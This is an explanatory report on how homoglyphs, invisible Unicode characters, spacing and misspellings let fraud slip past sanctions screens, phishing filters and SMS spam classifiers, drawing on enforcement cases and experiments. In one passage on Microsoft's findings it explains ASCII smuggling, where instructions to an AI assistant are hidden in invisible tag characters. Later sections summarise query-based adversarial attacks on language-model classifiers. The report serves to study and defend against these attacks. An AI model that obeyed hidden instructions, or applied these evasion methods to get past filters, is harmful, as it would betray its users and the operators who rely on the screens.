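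Screening software can miss partial matches even when it is set to "fuzzy". Cobham, a defence and aerospace supplier, chose that setting to catch them, but its third-party software still returned only names that contained every word in the search. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018) reports that a Cobham subsidiary searched for "Almaz Antey Telecom", a Russian customer majority-owned by the sanctioned company Almaz-Antey. The parent's entry did not contain "Telecom", so the software returned nothing, and the subsidiary shipped the goods. Cobham settled for $87,507.

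In the Cobham case, the customer's name contained an extra word, so cleaning up characters would not have helped. Edit similarity would not have helped much either, because "Almaz Antey" and "Almaz Antey Telecom" are eight edits apart, which gives a similarity score of 0.58. A rule that searched the customer's name for the two unusual words in the listed name would have found both words.

Spelling differences also arise when people write a foreign name in the Latin alphabet. In February 2023 a person under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. Compared with the sanctions list, the passport had one changed and one extra character in the forename, one changed character in the surname, and no middle name. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the British Treasury's sanctions office, describes the character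 changes as common equivalents when Russian names are put into English. For example, "Yuri" and "Iurii" are spellings of the same Russian name, but they are two edits apart, with a similarity of 0.60.

The bank's sanctions screen raised no alert. A separate screen for politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and others close to them) flagged the customer the next day, because its commercial list included the passport spelling. OFSI concluded that either better handling of the character changes or a fuller sanctions list might have prevented the failure. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, drew a narrower lesson for law firms in its *Sanctions enforcement update* (2026), which stresses fuzzy matching.

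On 20 February a human reviewer then worked out who the customer was, but wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted its sanctions. This mistake allowed £75,000 of the £76,000 paid into the account to arrive between that day and 24 February, when the bank recognised that the customer was sanctioned. OFSI fined the bank £160,000 for processing 24 payments, after halving the penalty because the bank had reported the breach itself.

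OFAC (2020) reported that Amazon's screening software did not flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", although Crimea was under American sanctions. "Krimea" is one edit from "Crimea", a similarity of 0.83, so even a fairly strict fuzzy match could have caught it. But the software also failed to flag "Yalta", a correctly spelled Crimean city, and, in several hundred instances, correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. Spelling therefore explains only part of the $134,523 settlement. OFAC found a similar mixture of faults at Payoneer, a payments company. Its "weak algorithms" let close matches through, and it also failed to screen banks' identifier codes.

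### Accident or evasion?

Most of these differences look accidental. SIS had been an Apple developer for more than six years when OFAC listed it, so probably no one wrote "DOO" to get past a sanctions check. The law firm Arnold & Porter did see signs of evasion in the case, but in the transfer of apps to other companies (*The US Government Increases Pressure on Industry to "Know-Your-Customers" and "Know-Your-Suppliers"*, 2019). The sanctioned customer at Halifax used the spelling in a British passport.

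OFAC's notice on the Amazon case calls "Krimea" a common alternative spelling and does not accuse shoppers of evading the screen. Press coverage suggested more deliberate behaviour. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that, according to Amazon, shoppers had got round the software by putting spelling errors such as "Krimea" in their addresses. But shoppers had little reason to disguise the region, since the software did not flag "Yalta".

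The cases also do not show how often name checks fail. Most became public because a firm found its own mistake and reported it, so a person who evaded a screen might never appear in a notice. JPMorgan Chase re-screened 188 million client records and found the six customers its old system had missed. OFAC did not publish how many listed customers that system had caught, so the miss rate is unknown. Supervisors can measure the miss rate more directly by testing screens with altered names.

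These were sanctions checks, but fraud screens that compare names have the same weakness. If a shop keeps a list of names and addresses from earlier frauds, a formatting difference can hide a returning fraudster. A bank that gave "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." a similarity of 0.40 in a payee check would warn a customer who was paying the right company.

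## How do fraudsters use surface changes in emails and text messages?

The name checks mostly failed because of accidents, but phishing emails also contain surface changes that are clearly deliberate. The largest recent example is the campaign that put invisible tag characters inside words such as "funding". *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) is Microsoft's full account of the campaign, published on 3 September 2026. The emails offered business loans and lines of credit. Such offers often lead to fraud or stolen passwords, but Microsoft did not report how many people replied or lost money.

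### An invisible character inside "funding"

Microsoft found the campaign while searching emails for ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker hides instructions to an AI assistant in invisible characters. Security researchers had shown that whole instructions can be written using the Unicode Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F), which contains an invisible counterpart of every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. The technique is named after ASCII, the older character set that the block copies. A person sees nothing, but an AI assistant that reads the raw text may obey the instructions. Microsoft's researchers wrote a detection rule that searched emails for tag characters. After they excluded flag emojis, some of which contain these characters, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding test messages.

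The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. When the researchers opened a sample, they found that the sender had put a single invisible "tag space" (U+E0020) in the middle of financial words, rather than hiding instructions.

In the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million of these messages every weekday and almost none on Sundays, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mailing. By late March, the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply again after 15 May, and a small number of messages continued until mid-June.

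TNW's news article *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that Microsoft gives two dates for the campaign's peak, 11 and 26 February. The two are probably compatible. The earlier date comes from a chart that covers only the week before and the week after the campaign began, so 11 February could be the highest day on that chart but not overall.

Besides using an invisible character, the sender spread the messages across 148 finance-themed domains on 9 February. The busiest domain accounted for 30,442 messages, a little over 2% of the day's total, so blocking any one domain would have stopped very little. The names were easy to invent, since the 20 busiest domains recombined just 28 words, among them "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

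The sender also relayed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate and widely used email-marketing platform that replaces the links in each message with links to its own tracking domains. A filter that checked the reputation of the links or the sending computers would therefore have been checking ActiveCampaign's reputation.

The campaign did not depend on tag characters. Fortra, a security company, described an earlier phase in September 2025. According to TNW, the sender was then using the same platform to send AI-written phishing emails to people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. The tag characters appeared months later, and the campaign continued after the sender stopped using them.

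Splitting words with invisible characters is an old trick. Microsoft lists zero-width spaces, soft hyphens (which normally show only at the end of a line) and homoglyphs among the characters that spammers have used for years. The use of an obscure block of characters and the number of messages were new.

### Did the invisible characters help?

Microsoft reports that its email filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on catching the tag characters, including sender and link reputation, authentication checks and trained classifiers. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the visible words in it, where "funding" appears intact. TNW concluded that the evasion had failed.

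That is a fair description of what happened to these emails in Microsoft's filter, but the figure does not show whether the invisible characters worked against the parts of the filter that analyse text. The filter flags a message from a domain with a bad reputation whether or not the text classifier detects the word "funding". Measuring the effect of the tag characters would require running the same emails through the same classifier with the words intact and comparing the results. Microsoft did not publish such a comparison.

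At the peak of 2.37 million emails a day, the remaining 1% would be 23,700 emails. Microsoft does not say how many of these its tag-character rule caught or how many reached an inbox. It also sells the product it is describing, and outsiders cannot check its data. A smaller email provider with fewer filtering layers could have had a much worse result.

It is also unclear from the sender's behaviour whether the characters helped. The sender used them for three months, which might suggest that they did, but then continued the campaign without them, which might suggest otherwise.

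ActiveCampaign told Microsoft before publication that it had tested the technique on its own content-moderation systems and found that messages with invisible characters "receive the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents". It also treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious.

The first part of the statement offers limited reassurance, because two versions of a message also get the same verdict if the system approves both, and ActiveCampaign did not disclose the verdicts. Millions of these emails left through infrastructure associated with the platform. Perhaps ActiveCampaign's systems would have approved many of them with "funding" written normally. If so, the tag characters were meant for the recipients' filters and made no difference to ActiveCampaign's.

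### How often phishing emails contain surface changes

Microsoft's signature could find only tag characters, so its counts don't measure how common other surface changes are. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, studied 386 phishing emails that people had reported in 2024 to SignalSpam, a French organisation. They inspected each email's source code and visible version by hand and recorded which of ten techniques it contained.

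They chose the sample size with a standard formula for estimating a proportion:

*n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

Here *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected share (0.5 is the most cautious assumption) and *E* is the margin of error, 5 percentage points. The formula assumes a random sample, but these were emails that users of one reporting service had noticed and reported, so the results may not apply to phishing in general.

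The same study ran each email through SpamAssassin 4.0.1 and used a regression to estimate how each technique related to the email's spam score, holding the other techniques constant. The last two columns of the table show the results.

| Technique | Emails | Share | Difference in SpamAssassin score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text inside an image | 181 | 47.0% | −0.58 | Barely |
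| Base64 encoding | 120 | 31.2% | −1.94 | Yes |
| Invalid HTML | 111 | 28.8% | +2.22 | Yes |
| Harmless plain-text version beside the HTML | 81 | 21.0% | −0.30 | No |
| Hidden passages of ordinary text | 59 | 15.3% | +1.70 | No |
| Hidden random strings | 58 | 15.1% | +1.88 | No |
| Capitalised HTML tags | 20 | 5.2% | +0.02 | No |
| Words split by HTML tags | 16 | 4.2% | +0.16 | No |
| Homoglyphs | 1 | 0.3% | One email only | No |
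| Phishing content in an attachment | 1 | 0.3% | One email only | No |

Capitalised tags, split words and homoglyphs are the clearest surface changes in the table. Together they occurred in at most 37 emails, just under 10%, and in fewer if any email contained more than one of them. The study had no separate category for invisible characters placed inside words, so it does not show how common Microsoft's pattern was in 2024.

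Nearly half of the emails put their message in a picture. These senders do not need to disguise words such as "password" or "Bitcoin", because a classifier that reads only text receives almost none of the message. Hiding passages of ordinary text, such as news articles or Wikipedia entries, is a version of the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek tested, except that the recipient never sees the added words.

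Not every item in the table is evidence of evasion. Honest companies also send newsletters that are mostly images, and Base64, a way of writing any data with a small set of plain characters, is a standard part of email. Dalmiere and colleagues did not examine honest emails for comparison. If 31% of honest emails also used Base64, its presence would not help distinguish phishing from honest email.

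### What the SpamAssassin scores add

The regression had the form

score = 4.23 + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₁₀*x*₁₀,

where each *x* is +1 if the email contains a technique and −1 if it does not. An email with a technique therefore differs from one without it by twice the coefficient *β*. For Base64, *β* was −0.97, which gives the difference of −1.94 in the table. Against SpamAssassin's threshold of 5.0, a difference of two points can easily decide the result.

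Capitalised tags had a coefficient of 0.01 with a *p*-value of 0.98, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for claiming an association. But only 20 emails contained such tags, and the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.78, which, when doubled, is a range from 1.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher. The result is consistent with a filter that ignores capitals in tags or one that responds to them quite strongly.

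By the same equation, an email with none of the ten techniques would score about 3.5. This is a rough estimate because several of the coefficients are uncertain, but it suggests that SpamAssassin would have passed a typical undisguised phishing email in this collection. Adding invalid HTML would raise the score to about 5.7, enough for SpamAssassin to block the email. If the senders broke their HTML to confuse filters, as Dalmiere and colleagues suppose, they probably made SpamAssassin more likely to block their emails.

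The lower scores for Base64 do not prove that it helped anyone evade the filter. SpamAssassin decodes Base64 before it applies its rules to the message body, so encoding alone should not hide a word from those rules. The scores may be lower because more skilled phishers use mailing software that encodes text this way and also write less suspicious emails. Together, the ten techniques accounted for about 49% of the variation in scores. The rest came from things the study did not measure, such as headers, links and wording.

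### Capitals in markup and in words

The capitals in this study were in the HTML code, where recipients do not see them. The tag "span", which marks a piece of text, works the same if the sender writes it as "SPAN" or "sPaN". Dalmiere and colleagues believe that capitalised tags serve no legitimate purpose and are meant to get past filters that look for the lower-case form. This is convincing for "sPaN" but less so for "SPAN", because older email programs and web editors routinely wrote tags in capitals, and a phisher who copied an old template would have copied the capitals too.

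Neither this study nor Microsoft's account describes fraudsters relying on capitals in visible words to evade a filter. Phishers write words like "URGENT" in capitals, but usually to alarm the reader. Capitals would be a poor way to evade SpamAssassin, which penalises them, but they could defeat a case-sensitive keyword rule. This tactic would be hard to recognise, because the capitals would look like ordinary emphasis.

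### Look-alike letters in sender names

Homoglyphs appeared in only one of the 386 French emails. Even if the sample were random, a single case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, or 14,000 in every million emails.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells email-security software, has described three cases from real phishing attacks. In one, the attackers shared a Google Drive file from an account whose display name used look-alike letters to imitate a large American financial company. The built-in filters did not recognise it as impersonation. In another, an email posing as a request to sign a document reached the inbox. Its sender name contained a disguised "Confidential", and its subject line contained a disguised "Financial Statement" and the name of the target's employer. The third claimed to come from Spotify and asked the recipient to update their payment details.

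Palo Alto Networks suggests that the look-alike letters are meant both to deceive the reader and to get past filters. In a web address they can deceive the reader, because an attacker cannot register a domain that a bank already owns and needs one that looks the same. In a display name, however, the sender can usually type anything, and "Spotify" in ordinary letters would deceive the recipient just as well. Look-alike letters in a display name or subject line therefore make sense mainly as a way to evade software, such as a rule that looks for well-known brands in emails from unrelated addresses.

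These changes may not be why the messages got past filters. The company says the disguised letters got the document-signing email delivered, but nobody sent the same email without them to compare. In the Google Drive case, the notification came through Google's own service, and filters might have let it through for that reason alone.

### Scam text messages

There is less evidence for text messages. Gen Digital, which sells antivirus software, warns consumers that some scam texts use "weird characters" to bypass filters and that some put look-alike letters in brand names. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that invisible characters and homoglyphs in test messages survived delivery by SMS and by RCS, the internet-based successor to SMS. These tests do not show that fraudsters use the same characters.

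Unusual characters can also make text messages, unlike emails, more expensive to send. A single SMS holds 160 characters from the basic alphabet, but only 70 if any character is from outside it, such as a Cyrillic "a". Adding one homoglyph can therefore make the sender pay for two or three messages instead of one.

The best collection of scam texts that got past a filter comes from Britain, where people can report suspicious messages to the number 7726. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (*An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, 2025) examined about 1.2 million text-message reports that one mobile operator received between March and July 2024. After removing duplicates and sorting the messages with the help of a language model, they counted 213,659 different scam texts.

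Some senders used misspelt names, such as "evroi" for the parcel company Evri and "santandar" for the bank Santander. Agarwal and colleagues describe these as impersonation. A misspelt name could also get past a rule that blocks the exact name, but an attentive reader may notice it, unlike a homoglyph. In a random sample of 100 web domains from the scam texts, 67 also imitated a brand, often by adding other words to its name.

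Most of the scam texts that reached users, however, did not need to disguise anything. About 78% contained no link. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that operators may have become better at blocking links, or that scammers may have moved away from them. The most common type was the "wrong number" scam, which opens with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else and asks for money only much later. The opening message contains no suspicious words for a filter to catch.

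The 78% is probably too high. The researchers put 123,428 messages with links in an "unknown" category because no security company had flagged the link. If all of those were scams, about 170,000 scam texts would have had links and 167,000 would not, so roughly half would still have had no link to hide.

For the American study *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for those that push a link, though these rates partly reflect how many people chose to post on Reddit. Every type of scam in the collection included disguised web addresses, most often made with link-shortening services, which hide the destination without changing any letters in the message.

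Researchers cannot use this collection to count how many scammers altered their letters. The messages came from screenshots that people had posted, which do not preserve invisible characters. A program that reads text from a picture will also tend to record a Cyrillic "a" as a Latin one. Lu and colleagues then converted everything to lowercase and ran a spellchecker, so "FREE pr1ze" could have entered their data as "free prize". These steps help with sorting scams by topic, but they remove most surface changes a fraudster might have made. To count those changes, researchers would need the original characters, which reports forwarded to 7726 are more likely to preserve.

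None of these studies examined marketplace listings or payment references, and their results may not apply to either. A fraudulent seller who disguises a product's name also hides the listing from buyers who search for it, unless the marketplace's search engine normalises text better than its fraud screen does. In many payment frauds, the victim types the reference on the fraudster's instructions. The fraudster can tell the victim to write "gift" instead of "investment", or to leave out a space, but people have no ordinary way to type an invisible character. Misleading words are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than altered characters in payment references.

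## How far does detection fall in controlled experiments?

In a controlled experiment, researchers run the same message through the same classifier with and without the change, a comparison that was missing from the phishing campaigns. Published results range from no loss of detection to almost total loss. Much of the variation seems to depend on how heavily the researchers altered each message and whether they could try again after a failure.

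### Mild changes to a few text messages

In March 2026, Hummel and colleagues presented a test of DistilBERT on the SMS Spam Collection, a public set of 5,574 text messages released more than ten years ago. They kept 558 messages for testing. Before any changes, the model caught 66 of the 71 spam messages, a detection rate of 93%, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 487 legitimate ones.

The researchers applied the digits, extra spaces and closing phrase in turn to a few spam messages, keeping the earlier changes at each step. They chose all the changes in advance and did not adjust them in response to the model's answers, so the experiment did not simulate an attacker who queries the model repeatedly.

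No caught message slipped through, but such a small selection leaves a wide range of possible flip rates. If a tester alters *n* caught messages and none flips, the highest true flip rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If ten randomly chosen caught messages are altered and the classifier still catches them all, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such messages that would escape detection is 26%. If Hummel and colleagues had altered all 66 caught messages and none had escaped, the limit would have been 4.4%.

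Some of the messages contained words such as "WINNER" and "FREE" in capitals, but the experiment could not test the effect of capitalisation because the model is uncased.

### Spaces between all the letters

Much heavier changes produced much larger losses. In *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems*, Salman, Ikram and Kaafar (2022) assembled 53,286 English text messages, 27% of them spam, and trained 31 classifiers. They set aside 225 spam messages to alter and listed the 200 most frequent words in the spam. For the spacing test, they put spaces between the letters of each listed word, so "payment" became "p a y m e n t". Other tests used homoglyphs, random character swaps (which here include deleted, inserted and substituted letters) or paraphrase. They do not describe an attacker adjusting a failed message and trying again.

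For seven of the classifiers, the table shows the percentage of the 225 spam messages each one caught. LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. fastText is a small, fast model. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates two classes.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Spacing | Homoglyphs | Character swaps | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 89.8 | 24.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 77.8 |
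| DistilBERT, uncased | 95.1 | 43.1 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.9 | 51.6 | Not reported | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 90.2 | 34.2 | 91.1 | 83.1 | 78.2 |
| fastText | 87.1 | 37.8 | 61.3 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| LSTM | 75.1 | 9.8 | 42.2 | 56.0 | 53.3 |
| SVM with word vectors | 83.1 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 76.0 |

BERT caught 202 of the unaltered messages but only 56 after their spacing was changed. Its flip rate, the share of caught messages that it missed once altered, was therefore at least 72%, and slightly higher if it caught any altered messages whose originals it had missed. Paraphrasing, which changes the wording, lowered BERT's detection rate by only 12 percentage points, compared with 65 for spacing.

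Spacing was the most damaging change for 11 of the 15 deep-learning models in the study. For the other four, it was a hybrid change that combined spacing with look-alike symbols. BERT's detection rate was 40.0% with the hybrid change, higher than with spacing alone. The added symbols, such as "@" in place of "a", may have served as signs of spam, as digits may have in Hummel and colleagues' test.

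Homoglyphs did not reduce XLM-RoBERTa's detection of spam. Its training data covered many languages, including some written in Cyrillic. This may explain the result, but the mixture of alphabets could also have helped the model identify spam.

The baseline detection rates in this study should be treated with caution. RoBERTa caught only 609 of 1,665 spam messages (37%) in the ordinary test set, but 93% of the 225 unaltered messages. The LSTM caught 96% in the ordinary test set and 75% of the 225. Salman and colleagues do not explain these gaps. They drew the 225 messages from the whole collection, so some may also have been in the data used to train certain models. A model that had memorised the clean messages would start with an inflated detection rate, which would make its fall look larger. Comparing two changes on the same model is safer because both are applied to the same messages.

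The altered set also contained no honest messages, so it could not show false positives. One model, trained only on examples of spam, caught 66% of the unaltered messages and 96% after character swaps. The higher rate does not mean it had become a better filter, because it had also flagged 9,899 of 10,020 honest messages in the ordinary test.

### Homoglyphs that turned honest mail into spam

Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, studied homoglyphs in email. They used 1,500 spam and 3,672 honest emails from Enron1, a public collection built around the mail of Enron, an American energy company. They trained four older kinds of classifier (a decision tree, a random forest, naive Bayes and an SVM) on 80% of the emails and tested them on the rest. They replaced a fixed set of seven Latin letters, including "a", "e" and "o", with their Cyrillic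 look-alikes, without querying the classifiers.

All four classifiers scored close to 100% when all the emails used ordinary letters. When only the test emails contained Cyrillic letters, accuracy, recall and the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell by about half, and precision fell by about 20%. Recall normally means the share of spam that a filter catches, and precision the share of flagged items that are spam. The result therefore looks as if the Cyrillic homoglyphs let half of the spam through.

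The detailed counts point to something else. Sokolov and colleagues altered the honest test emails as well as the spam, and most of the errors were honest emails that the classifiers flagged. An invented set of results shows how this fits the published measures. The test set held about 1,034 emails, roughly 300 of them spam. Suppose a classifier still catches all 300 but also flags 517 of the 734 honest emails:

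accuracy = (300 + 217) / 1,034 = 50%

precision averaged over both classes = (734 × 1 + 300 × 300/817) / 1,034 = 82%

If recall is also averaged over both classes, weighted by class size, it equals accuracy and falls to 50% too. These figures match the reported losses, although the classifier in the example catches every spam email. The study therefore shows that homoglyphs make these classifiers less accurate, but not that spam detection falls by a large amount.

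The direction of the error depends on how a classifier treats a message when it recognises very few of the words. In the logistic regression example with "claim your free prize now", a message with no known words scored −3 and passed as honest. The Enron classifiers apparently tended to label such messages as spam. The same letter changes could therefore cause false negatives in one screen and false positives in another.

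In a third experiment, Sokolov and colleagues made the replacements in the training emails too, and all the measures returned to nearly 100%. This is limited evidence that such training solves the problem, because the replacement always follows the same rule and turns each English word into exactly one new string. A classifier that counts words can learn the new strings as easily as the old ones. A fraudster who changes different letters in each message would produce many versions of each word, and the classifier would have few examples of each.

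The team also sent two versions of a fraudulent-looking email through a live business email service. The filter flagged the ordinary version, but the version with Cyrillic letters reached the inbox. Most field reports lack this kind of paired comparison, but this is a single pair, and the service's filter may have changed since 2020.

### An attacker who can keep trying

The fixed changes in these three studies are a weak form of attack. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who could query a model without limit but could not see its internal workings. The attacks used invisible characters, homoglyphs, and control characters that reverse the displayed order of text or delete a neighbouring character. None of the models screened for fraud, and the closest were classifiers that look for toxic comments, label emotions or judge whether one sentence contradicts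 another.

Their program searches for the best place to make each edit. It starts with 32 random versions of a text, each with up to five edits, and queries the model with all of them. It then combines features of existing versions into new ones, keeps a new version if it does at least as well as the old one, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. These settings require roughly 350 queries per text. Against a toxic-comment classifier from IBM, a search took 18 seconds on average.

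Homoglyphs, reordering and deletion cut that classifier's performance on 250 toxic sentences by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, on a DistilBERT model that labels emotions, or on a BERT model that finds names in text. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models' tokenisers probably ignored the three zero-width characters used in the tests. If so, even a search with hundreds of queries could not help, because the edits never reached the models.

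The sentence-comparison model, a version of RoBERTa, was vulnerable even to a single edit. In a harder test, the attacker had to make the model give a particular one of three answers, and with five edits this worked up to 80.0% of the time. That figure includes attempts where the target was the correct answer, so about a third of attempts would succeed with no edits.

Fraud screens often return a decision without a score. This offered little protection in Boucher and colleagues' experiment, where hiding the probabilities and showing the attacker only the chosen answer reduced the attack's success rate from 80.0% to 79.6%.

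The attacker might not need to query the target. Boucher and colleagues found that sentences altered to attack Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa. The test used only 20 sentences and involved translation systems, so it is unclear how well text altered to evade one fraud screen would evade another.

### Newer results for SMS filters

*Bad Characters* left open whether its attacks would work on spam. In 2026 Salman and colleagues used the published code to try them on text messages, and also tried six other changes, three of which were typing errors. They altered 300 spam messages from a collection of about 67,000 spanning 2012 to 2024, then tested the altered messages on models downloaded from a public website, classifiers they had trained themselves, and three phone apps that filter texts.

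The 2026 study's own BERT classifier caught 99.0% of the unaltered messages and 94.1% after spacing. In the 2022 comparison, BERT had dropped from 89.8% to 24.9%. The newer model had more and fresher training data, but it was also tested on a much milder change, with one space inserted rather than all the letters of a word separated.

Homoglyphs, however, reduced the same BERT classifier's detection rate to 41.3%. Three older kinds of classifier, including an SVM and a random forest, fell below 20% under every change.

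Results from the downloaded models support the explanation that the effect of invisible characters depends on the tokeniser. Detection fell from 99.7% to 17.6% for a model built on RoBERTa, whose tokeniser works with bytes and keeps such characters. For six other models, it fell by between 4 and 23 percentage points. The 99.7% figure is doubtful, however, because the same model caught only 68% of spam in the larger test set from which the 300 messages came.

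To test the three phone apps, the researchers sent the messages from a newly registered SIM card and checked by hand whether each app flagged them. The table shows the average of the three apps' detection rates.

| Change | Average detection (%) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | – |
| Homoglyphs | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Invisible characters | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| One space inside a word | 51.2 | 31.3 |
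| Deleted letter | 59.4 | 23.1 |
| Swapped letters | 65.9 | 16.6 |
| Inserted letter | 65.9 | 16.5 |
| Look-alike digit or symbol | 68.8 | 13.7 |
| Similar word | 71.1 | 11.4 |

The apps are commercial products that people use on their phones, so this result is closer to practice than any test on a researcher's own model. One space inside a word lowered detection by an average of 31 points in the apps, compared with only 5 in the BERT classifier.

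Salman and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit messages and see the verdicts, but some of their results do not look like the product of repeated attempts. One downloaded model caught 78.3% of the original messages and 89.0% after letter insertions. An attacker who could test each message would have kept the original whenever only the edited version was caught. The researchers probably created one altered version of each message and gave it to every system. If so, the reported drops in detection are closer to the rate at which fixed edits change a verdict than to the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

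### Capitals on their own

None of these experiments changed only the capitals. The 2022 comparison included RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which distinguish capital from lower-case letters, but none of its six changes altered case alone.

*UniCase* reports the most relevant measurement for a cased model, a loss of 5.88 points on general English tasks when all the text was in capitals. That loss can't be converted into a flip rate for fraud, because a lower score can come from missed frauds, honest items wrongly flagged, or both.

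Capitals may lower detection by breaking up a telltale word, or raise it by acting as a sign of spam themselves. The effect could also differ between a single capitalised word and a whole message in capitals. These experiments therefore do not support a general claim that capitals help fraudsters get past trained classifiers.

### Can the changes be ranked?

Changes can be meaningfully ranked only when researchers apply them to the same messages and the same model. In the app test, homoglyphs and invisible characters reduced detection the most, followed by a space inside a word, then typing errors, digits or symbols in place of letters, and similar words. The three-point gap between homoglyphs and invisible characters is too small to mean much, because with about 300 messages, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 6 points.

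The order was different in the 2022 comparison, where spacing did far more damage than homoglyphs to BERT, DistilBERT and several other systems. This is probably because spacing changed more of the text, as a space after each letter leaves no part of a word intact. In both studies, spaces inside words did more damage than random typing errors to most of the systems.

The changes may differ in strength even within one study. In the 2026 test, the typing errors affected at most one character per word, but the homoglyph and invisible-character attacks came from separate software with its own settings. Comparing changes of equal size, such as one altered character in each of three words, would give a fairer ranking.

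### Why real losses may be smaller

Some of the altered messages would work poorly as frauds. In one example from the 2022 study, character swaps turn "You may get a $750" into "You Qmay gjt a $7Q0". The reader can no longer tell how much money is on offer, so this is not a surface change as defined here. Many people would still understand "p a y m e n t", but it might make them suspicious. The researchers intended their changes to preserve the meaning, but they do not report asking readers whether it was preserved. A message that passes the filter therefore counts as a success in the experiment even if it would not convince anyone.

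The experiments also remove most of the other evidence a deployed filter could use. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect the result. A deployed filter may check whether the number is new, whether it has sent the same text to thousands of people, or whether the link leads to a suspicious site. Microsoft's filter used signals like these to flag over 99% of the emails with invisible characters.

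The evidence is mixed on another common objection, that the datasets are old. Enron emails are a poor model of present-day business mail, and a classifier trained on them may learn the habits of one company. Age may matter less for text messages. Salman and colleagues tested their BERT classifier on 913 scam texts from a separate collection published in 2024, and it caught 910. They did not alter those messages, so the test shows that the model recognises newer scams but not whether it would recognise altered ones.

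### Why real losses may be larger

A fraudster can try more than one version. Suppose a fixed change defeats the classifier 5% of the time, roughly the effect of spacing on the 2026 BERT classifier. If the attacker tries *k* different changes and each has an independent chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If a single change has a 5% chance (*q*) of flipping the classifier's decision, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent: a message that is still detected after nine changes is probably hard to disguise. Even so, a low flip rate for one change is poor evidence that a classifier is safe against someone who can try many.

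The number of attempts a fraudster gets depends on the screen. Someone who sends test emails to their own mailbox can easily send more, as in the query attacks that Lowd and Meek studied. The 350 queries per text in *Bad Characters* would be much harder to make against a payment screen, where the fraudster could lose an account or a stolen card with each rejected attempt.

Filters also miss some spam that nobody has altered, and the loss from surface changes should be compared with that baseline. In the 2026 study, the three phone apps missed between 8% and 27% of unaltered spam. Three online spam-checking services missed 17%, 69% and 85%, and the one that missed 17% also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

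## Are large language models harder to fool with surface changes?

The classifiers in those experiments learnt to detect spam from labelled examples, but a large language model can judge a message without any. In the most detailed test so far, GPT-4 caught nearly all of 300 spam messages, with or without surface changes. Another model in the same test missed more spam when the messages contained invisible characters. Researchers have hardly tested newer models.

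### How a language model screens a message

The operator's software adds an instruction to the message and sends both to the model as one sequence of tokens. Lu, Butler and colleagues, for example, asked the models "Does this text look like a scam or not?" and told them to reply only "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The software then searches the reply for one of the permitted answers.

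Some systems also give the operator a score. The model assigns one raw value to "scam" and another to "honest", and the difference between them replaces *z* in the logistic regression formula. A surface change flips the verdict only if it moves that difference across the threshold. An operator who receives only a word cannot adjust the threshold directly and has to change the instruction instead. Operators can also include labelled examples in the instruction (few-shot prompting) or train the model further on their own messages (fine-tuning).

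### Why broad training may help

General-purpose language models are trained on a huge amount of text, much of it written by people who mistype, run words together or replace letters with digits. A large model's training data therefore probably includes spellings like "pr1ze", which don't appear in the few thousand clean messages that a classifier might be trained on. The large model can also use the rest of the sentence to work out an altered word.

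Results from smaller models partly support this explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained only on the study's text messages with two models first trained on general text in many languages. Heavy use of homoglyphs, invisible characters and misspellings cut a random forest's F1 score from 0.94 to 0.04. The score of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, fell only from 0.94 to 0.80, even though the researchers targeted the words that most affected its predictions. However, the test set contained only about 71 malicious messages, and broad training does not always protect a model. Salman and colleagues' BERT classifier was also trained on general text first, but it missed most spam that contained homoglyphs.

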